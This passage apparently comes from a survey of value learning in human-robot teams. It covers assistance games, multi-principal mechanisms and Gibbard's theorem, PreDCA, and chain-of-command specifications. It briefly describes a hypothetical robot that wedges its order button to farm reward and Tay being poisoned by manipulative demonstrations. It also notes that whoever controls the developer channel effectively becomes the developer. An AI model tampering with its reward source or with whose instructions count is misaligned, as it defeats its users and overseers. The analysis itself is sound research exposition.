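Specified Orchestration is more a benchmark than a practical method. Full access means a million steps, since that first tenth was 100,000. At one action per second, a person would need more than eleven days without sleep to take that many actions. Bhambri and colleagues instead used one program to supply the actions and another to judge the clips. They treat the result as a loose upper limit on what such learning could achieve, and point out that a policy trained for one partner may not suit another.

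The study is often relevant to arguments about fixed roles, but it varied only whether the person kept to one plan and how much of the machine's training included seeing her actions. In every simulation, she knew the reward, acted and answered the machine's questions. The simulations are good evidence that a machine learns more easily from a predictable partner, and a fixed role is one way to make a partner predictable.

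### Whose preferences the work should suit

In an assistance game, only the person's preferences count. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) drops this rule for teams without a strict principal and assistant. In its example, a person and a robot unload a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glasses, and the robot handles plates more safely than other things, so a good division of labour has to suit them both.

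They call the problem Interactive Contribution Preference Learning. The team's reward has three parts, which in their experiments they simply add:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(s, a^R, a^H, s') + R_{\text{robot}}(s, a^R, s') + R_{\text{human}}(s, a^H, s').$$

The task reward covers getting the job done. The other two rewards cover how well each player's contribution suits that player. Both players know the task reward and the robot's individual reward, but only the person knows the person's individual reward.

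The robot's own limits change what her actions mean. Suppose each player must take either the glasses or the plates. Plates are worth 3 to the robot and glasses 0, while glasses are worth *g* to her and plates *p*. If she takes the glasses, the team gets *g* + 3, and if she takes the plates, it gets *p*. She should therefore take the glasses whenever

$$p - g < 3.$$

She might take the glasses even if she would rather have the plates, because the robot is so much better with plates. A robot that ignored this would conclude that she likes handling glasses. If she takes the plates instead, the robot can infer that she prefers them by at least 3.

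Zhao and colleagues' robot makes this inference with Bayes' rule. It assumes that she is noisily rational and *optimistic*, meaning that she picks her action as though the robot will respond with the best complementary one. A second version also steers towards situations in which it could learn more from her next action.

In simulation, a person and a robot had to clear away three kinds of object over six rounds, and heavy objects needed both players at once. Both versions of the robot reached the best possible reward with a perfectly rational person, whether that person was optimistic or assumed that the robot might do anything. When the simulated person taught, the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues did better, because only its model of the person included teaching. Seeking information lowered the reward in the first round or two and brought no significant gain later.

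Five people then tried all the robots in a pilot study. In the last round, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the information-seeking robot, 72% with the simpler version, 62% with a standard IRL method that learned one combined reward, and 48% with the pragmatic robot. The pragmatic robot's low score is consistent with what Milli and Dragan found about robots that expect to be taught, but five people are too few for a statistical test, and the researchers didn't run one.

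Giving the robot preferences of its own makes the partnership more equal, but only the robot learns, because the person knows the robot's reward from the start. Adding the person's and the robot's parts of the reward together also settles in advance how much each side's wishes count, which is harder to decide when several people disagree. The person's part covers only what she does herself, so in the dishwasher example she could express a liking for unloading glasses, but not a wish that the robot leave them alone.

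### Learning from the person's side of a fixed division of labour

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and assumes fixed roles. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but only the person knows how she wants the work done. For example, she may want the sauce on before the cheese, or no more than two ingredients on the shared table at once.

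Their method, PIE, uses the same list of weights **w** for both players:

$$R_{\text{pref}} = \mathbf{w}^\top\big(\phi_R(s, a^R) + \phi_H(s, a^H)\big).$$

Here $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ describe how each player's action relates to the possible preferences. Because the weights are the same, the robot can learn how to do its part from the person's own work. If she reaches for the sauce while the cheese is also in front of her, the robot can infer that it should pass the sauce first. Candon and colleagues call this *implicit* feedback. She can also give *explicit* feedback by pressing one of two buttons to approve or reject what the robot just did.

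Approval gives the robot more information than rejection. If the robot has five possible actions, approval means that the one it took was probably the best, while rejection means only that one of the other four would have been better. The person also rarely presses the button, because she is busy making a pizza, whereas nearly everything she does with the ingredients is implicit feedback.

Sharing the weights is reasonable only because the jobs don't overlap. In the dishwasher example, a person who always takes the glasses may be showing that she doesn't want the robot to touch them. If the robot gave "handles glasses" the same weight for both players, it would reach for them too. PIE also assumes that the robot must follow the person's preferences and has none of its own.

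| | Zhao and colleagues | Candon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The players divide the objects, and heavy ones need both | The robot passes ingredients and the person assembles |
| Whose preferences count | Both players' | The person's |
| What the robot learns from | Her actions | Her actions and her button presses |
| People tested | 5 | 21 |
| Main measure | Share of the best possible reward | Error in the inferred weights |
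| Result with people | 86% and 72% for the new methods, 62% and 48% for older ones | 0.85 with both signals, 0.91 with actions alone, 1.01 with buttons alone |
| Statistical support | No test | A trend (p = 0.07) |

In simulations of ten pizzas each, the average error was 0.15 with both signals, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The error was higher when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions, as in earlier studies of misspecification.

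The results with people were weaker. Each of the 21 participants made three pizzas after a practice one, and the differences in error were not statistically significant. Candon and colleagues also counted how often a robot using the learned weights would act against the person's preferences. This happened in 33% of the robot's actions when it learned from the person's actions alone, 36% when it used both signals, and 47% when it used buttons alone.

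The robot had not learned participants' preferences when it worked with them. It pursued only the right toppings, and the researchers estimated the preferences afterwards from recordings of the sessions. Participants had also picked their preference from a list, and the experimenter had checked that they understood it, so they were surer of what they wanted than most cooks are.

The two studies can't show whether fixed roles help, because they differ in task, measure, learning method and number of people, and neither tested the same team with and without fixed roles. PIE does show that fixing the roles lets the robot interpret each of the person's actions without working out what she expected it to do, a calculation that Zhao and colleagues' robot has to make at every step.

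### When the machine recommends and the person decides

A machine can also leave every decision to the person and only advise her. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied this arrangement in a simulated military search. A person goes through 40 buildings, some of which contain gunmen. Before each one, a recommender suggests whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds, and a person who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health.

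The recommender doesn't know how the person weighs health against time. It learns from whether she takes its advice, but people also follow advice because they trust the adviser. If *t* is her trust, between 0 and 1, and *q* is the probability that she would have chosen the recommended action anyway, the model says that she follows the advice with probability

$$t + (1 - t)\,q.$$

This makes agreement weak evidence of what she cares about. Suppose her trust is 0.8, and the recommender starts by treating her as equally likely to care mostly about health or mostly about time. On her own, she would have a 70% chance of sending in the armoured robot in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. If the recommender advises sending it, those chances rise to 94% and 86%. Her agreement therefore raises the probability that she cares mostly about health from 50% to only 52%, while a refusal would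 raise the probability that she cares mostly about time to 70%. The recommender learns even less from her agreement if she trusts it more.

Twenty-four students each completed three missions, one with each kind of recommender. One recommender assumed that the student's priorities matched its own. Another learned the student's priorities and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third adopted the priorities it learned.

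| | Assumes the same priorities | Learns hers but keeps its own | Learns hers and adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting a student's priorities significantly raised trust and agreement and lowered workload, while learning them without acting on them had almost no effect. Performance, scored by the priorities each student had stated beforehand, did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whichever recommender they had, so the adaptive one had only learned to recommend what they were already going to do.

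In their simulations, however, the person's trust can be low even when she and the recommender want the same thing, if both are extremely cautious. The recommender keeps advising protection based on the probability of danger, but she judges it by what happened. If a building turns out to be empty, using the armoured robot has only wasted time.

The benefit also depends on the machine's initial estimate of people's priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 54 people in total. When the recommender started with a good estimate based on earlier participants, learning each person's priorities didn't seem to improve trust or performance. When it started without such an estimate, learning raised trust and people's impression of the team's performance, but measured performance stayed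 the same. The 2024 work describes these experiments as an extension of its own, so they are not an independent confirmation.

A person who makes the final decision can ignore a recommender that has misjudged her priorities, which may be why the worse recommenders did no measurable harm. The experiments don't prove this, because the machine never made the decision in any of them. The protection would also be weaker where the recommender knows more than she does. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator couldn't see the broken bracket, and overruling a warning about it would have brought down the load.

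### When each side estimates the other

In the studies described so far, the machine had to work out what the person wanted, while the person either knew the machine's policy or judged it by its results. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had both sides learn. A person supervised a group of scout robots in an exploration game with several goals, and only she knew how much each goal mattered. The robots inferred her priorities from her corrections. She estimated which priorities the robots had inferred so far and based her corrections on that estimate. The robots also gave her explanations, which they chose by predicting how each would change her understanding of them.

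The robots' values are their estimate of the human's values and should approach her true values. Her estimate of the robots' values should approach whatever values they currently hold. If both happen, the team agrees and she knows it.

According to BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an account from a research institute with links to the team, the robots aligned with the user's values as early as 25% of the way into the game. Users had an accurate picture of the robots' values about halfway through. In a 20-round game, the robots would be aligned from about round 5, but their supervisor couldn't tell until about round 10, so she would spend about five rounds checking them unnecessarily.

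That delay matters for monitoring because a supervisor who can't tell what a machine has learned must either keep watching it or stop and simply trust it. The explanations give her a better basis for choosing. The figures come from one game whose goals the designers had listed in advance, so we can't use them to estimate how long she would need with a machine whose values are harder to describe.

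Two-way learning still leaves most of the roles in place. The person knows the true values and corrects the robots, which do the exploring. An older method called *cross-training*, which Kleine Büning and colleagues credit to Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), comes closer to changing roles during learning. The person first does the task while the robot influences the setting and updates its estimate of her reward. Then they swap, and the robot demonstrates what it has learned while she influences the setting. She is still the only one who knows the reward, and the robot's demonstration can show her what it has misunderstood.

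## Several people, and who counts as the one to be served

Even when a person and a robot swap jobs, the robot knows in advance whose reward function it has to learn. In a shared kitchen, though, it may have to serve several people who want different things, or work out which of the people around it are its users.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends CIRL to several people, called *principals*. Each principal cares only about her own reward, while the robot tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, usually the sum. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a principal may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants.

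### Two people and one pot

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that makes one pot of a drink each morning. The values below come from an example in a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020). The drinks are my addition.

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tea | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cocoa | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

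The robot asks each of them to divide one point among the drinks according to how much they want each one, then makes the drink with the most points. If both tell the truth, tea wins, which is worth 0.4 to each of them. But if Ana gives her whole point to coffee, coffee wins with 1 point, which is worth 0.6 to her. Ben can do the same with cocoa. If both exaggerate, coffee and cocoa tie, and the robot tosses a coin.

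| Ana's reward, then Ben's | Ben tells the truth | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells the truth | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Ana exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by exaggerating, and the same is true for Ben. They each end up with 0.3 on average, although both would have preferred tea.

Changing the rule would not solve the problem in general. A rule is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that a rule that doesn't use chance is straightforward only if it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person decide. In 1978 he showed that allowing chance adds little beyond picking one of these rules at random. For instance, the robot could toss a coin each morning to decide whose favourite to make. Neither Ana nor Ben could then gain by lying, but the robot would never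 make tea.

Fickinger and colleagues point out that when a robot learns from several people's demonstrations, the demonstrations are also a kind of vote. Gibbard's theorems therefore apply whenever people care much more about the robot's later behavior than about the demonstration itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning is easy to manipulate in this way. A common method pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward function whose best behaviour has the same average features. If Ana likes six spoonfuls of coffee in a pot and another drinker demonstrates four, the robot will settle on five. Ana can get her six by demonstrating eight. In general, if *N* people each give one demonstration, person *i* should aim for

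$$\phi(\tau_i) \approx N\,\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid \theta_i] - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j),$$

where φ(τ) lists the features of a demonstration and the expectation is what a robot serving her alone would produce. The follow-up proves that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation is no protection.

In a grid experiment in the original paper, whether a simulated person had reason to mislead depended on what the other teacher cared about. Her ordinary route was best for her if he cared about a feature she also liked, but she did better by distorting her route if he cared only about a feature that was worthless to her.

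The follow-up's real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Pranksters sent it large numbers of extreme messages and in less than a day had taught it to make racist remarks. They were demonstrating speech that differed from how they normally talk, and doing so took almost no effort.

### Making people live with their demonstrations

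Fickinger and colleagues address this problem by having the robot learn from actions that affect the people who take them. In their bandit version of the game, people first take turns choosing and experience the results, and then the robot chooses.

Suppose Ana and Ben take the same number of turns making the pot. The robot counts the drink each of them made most often as a vote, then makes one pot itself. If the votes differ, it makes whichever of the two drinks comes first in the order tea, cocoa, coffee. Ben always makes cocoa. If Ana always makes coffee, the robot will make cocoa, which is worth nothing to her. If she mostly makes tea, the robot will make tea, which is worth 0.4 to her, but she loses 0.2 for every pot of tea she makes instead of coffee. With one turn each, pretending to prefer tea gains her 0.4 and loses her only 0.2. With four turns each, she would have to make three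 pots of tea and lose 0.6, so she does better to make coffee.

The general condition follows from the same comparison. To change her vote, a person must spend at least half of her *T* turns on something other than her favourite. Each of these turns costs her at least ε, the gap between her favourite and the next best option. The change can gain her at most *C*, the value of her favourite. She therefore has no reason to pretend if

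$$\tfrac{T}{2}\,\varepsilon > C, \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}.$$

For Ana this is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6, so more than six turns guarantee honest behaviour whatever Ben does and however the robot breaks ties. The follow-up calls such arrangements *collegial*, because people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work.

Even one turn that counts can help. Take three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's values adding up to 1. A voter can gain by lying only when the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice gets her that choice. Lying pays if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which holds for a third of all possible sets of values. If she also has to live with her own vote once, lying pays for only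 a ninth of them, as the follow-up reports. (The original paper puts the reduction at one ninth, but the geometry gives two ninths.)

The condition on *T* assumes that the robot acts only once. If the robot will make the pot on 1,000 mornings, Ana can gain 1,000 times as much by pretending, and the guarantee holds only if each person takes more than 6,000 turns. The mechanism therefore works best when the robot does only a small share of the work.

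Honesty also doesn't lead to the best drink. When Ana pretended to prefer tea, the robot made tea, worth 0.8 in total, but when she was honest it made cocoa, worth 0.6. Honest demonstrations show only each person's favourite, and tea is nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that learns this way loses nothing with one person, but with several it can go on losing reward at a constant rate, even if they are all perfectly honest.

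They therefore propose a second mechanism, which reveals each person's full ranking. People take turns choosing, and the robot carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. Because people would rather have good things sooner, they start with their favourites and work down. An option earns one point each time someone ranks it first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The robot may stop early at random and pick any option with equal probability. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. With *M* options, the ratio of the best possible total to the mechanism's average total grows no faster than $\sqrt{M \log M}$.

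That guarantee is for the worst case, and it barely helps Ana and Ben. Coffee and cocoa get 4/3 points each and tea gets 1, so the mechanism earns about 0.66 on average, slightly less than the 0.67 from picking a drink at random. The rankings show that both put tea second, but not that it is a close second for both.

To add up rewards, the robot also has to compare how strongly different people feel. Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's values have the same total. The robot can't confirm this from behaviour, since tripling all of Ana's values would leave her ranking unchanged. But coffee would then be worth 1.8 in total and tea 1.6, so the robot should make coffee. Someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count before the robot can serve them both.

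### Finding the user from inside the world

A designer usually tells a machine where to look for the person's behaviour, but this can fail if the machine can tamper with that source. Suppose a kitchen robot treats whoever presses the buttons on its panel as its user, and gets a reward of 1 for each order it fills. Ana orders three cups of tea a day. If the robot wedges down the tea button, it will receive easy orders all day. Christiano's principle that a robot can't expect to shift its belief about a fixed θ doesn't prevent this, because the robot may know exactly what Ana wants and still, by its own definition, count the wedge as its user.

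In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, whose delegative methods let a machine hand decisions to an adviser, proposed that the machine should instead work out which agent brought it into being. She called the method PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a later version, which she has since renamed computational superimitation. In outline, the machine would take four steps:

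1. It considers hypotheses about the whole world, with itself as just one part, and looks for agents. To test whether the world is running a particular program, it asks whether anything would look different if that program had produced a different output. It then scores how well each program pursues a goal.
2. It looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
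3. It picks out the user. Ana is a precursor because she switched the robot on, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the cable. The machine can favour agents that resemble humans and whose actions affect it quickly. In the 2023 version, it starts up in a room with the user, where each can observe the other, and looks for this tight loop of cause and effect.
4. It infers the user's goal from the program she was running before it could influence her, and pursues that goal.

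The last step is meant to remove any reason to manipulate her, because nothing the machine does can change what she was like beforehand.

The score in the first step has to distinguish a real goal from an absurd one that fits the same behaviour. In its simplest form, it is

$$g(\pi) = \max_U \Big[\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U)\Big],$$

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates something, *U* is a possible goal, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve *U* at least as well as π does. Suppose Ana's goal takes 200 bits to describe and the simplest policy that achieves it as well as she does takes 1,000. The score for that goal is 800. "She wants to do exactly what she does" scores about zero, because describing the goal takes as many bits as describing her policy. "She wants nothing" also scores about zero, since the simplest policy of all achieves it.

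Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity could not rule out these explanations. Kosoy's score rules them out because it relies on the assumption that people pursue goals reasonably well. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, so the two results are compatible.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that very capable agents might score low, because a program that searches through every possible plan can be short. Ana's score, for example, would fall from 800 to 50 if a 250-bit search program could beat her. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards this version as a toy model. A more realistic one would account for a program's running time. Readers also found counterexamples to her conjecture that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely, though she thinks a modified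 version may be true.

Another objection is to the underlying theory. Its *monotonicity principle* would make a machine ignore a person's wish that a certain computation never run, such as a simulation of someone in pain. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which introduced the theory, calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Kosoy has since reported a solution she considers satisfactory.

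Even if the mathematics works, the tight loop may identify the wrong person as the user. A household robot probably first starts up in front of a factory technician, and Ana meets it weeks later. Kosoy's specification gives Ana no power to correct the mistake, since Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept and is pessimistic about designs that depend on it. Serving only the user's past self could also lock in the user's first preferences, as with the initial reward objective that Carroll and colleagues examined.

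Kosoy leaves groups of users mostly to future work, but the method already has to handle uncertainty about who the user is. If the machine gives Ana and Ben equal odds of being the user, it maximises the average of their rewards and makes tea, just as it would if it served both. It therefore still has to compare their feelings. Kosoy suggests improving on this with *Nash bargaining*, which maximises the product of the possible users' gains over a fallback. With a fixed fallback, tripling all of Ana's values does not change which option has the largest product. But Kosoy's fallback is the policy with the highest average, so tripling her values makes the fallback coffee, and no other drink would be an improvement for her.

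The whole proposal is still informal, and nobody has built a machine that works this way.

### Ranking the people in advance

The companies that make today's language models specify whom the models serve, so the models don't have to discover it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command. A later version has levels called root, system, developer and user, according to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide. OpenAI sets the rules at the top. A developer builds a product with the model, and a user talks to that product. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change.

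Suppose the developer of a shop's assistant has told it to discuss only the shop's own coffee machines. If Ana asks whether a rival's machine is cheaper, the assistant should decline to compare them. She can still ask for a shorter answer or one in Spanish, because the developer has left those choices open.

This ranking is close to the one-person rule that Gibbard's theorem allows. As under that rule, nobody gains by exaggerating what she wants, because each level chooses only from what the levels above have left open. But a user might gain by claiming to be the developer, or an intruder by getting access to the developer's instructions. The model receives only messages and their labels, so anyone who controls the developer's channel is in effect the developer, as with the wedge in the robot's panel. The ranking also doesn't help with Ana and Ben, who are both users.

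Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also distinguishes the company, operators (businesses that build on the model) and users. Claude is generally meant to trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against them.

OpenAI rejects a broad version of the assistance game. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow the chain of command, even where people might disagree with the result. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outside review of an earlier version, calls the structure "deontological", meaning that the model follows rules about whose instructions count instead of weighing everyone's interests.

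Such rules are easier to inspect than an inferred reward function, but they give a lot of power to whoever writes the top level. The 2025 *Model Spec* lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage as a goal, alongside helping developers and users and preventing serious harm. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, so users can't assume a model will follow the published ranking.

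### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an assistant should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. It should not aim to satisfy the preferences of any one party, whether a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. A pharmacist, for example, helps customers get what they ask for, but she won't sell a dangerous combination of drugs even if a customer insists or the sale would please the shop's owner.

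Ana and Ben could use this approach in their kitchen. Each values tea every morning at 0.4 and a coin toss between coffee and cocoa at 0.3, so they could agree on tea without deciding whose feelings are stronger. Once they have a rule, either can check whether the robot is following it, even without knowing what the other wants.

Gibbard's theorem still applies to negotiation, though. Ana could claim to hate tea to try to get coffee more often, and any procedure for choosing one of three drinks will reward some false claim of this kind unless it gives up another desirable property. The agreed standard may also not suit people who took no part in the negotiation, such as next week's guests. OpenAI's chain of command is partly a standard for an assistant's role, but a single company wrote it and can change it.

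A role standard also leaves the robot with things to learn. If the house rule is to make something that everyone present will enjoy, the robot still has to find out that Ben likes tea, even if he never makes it for himself.
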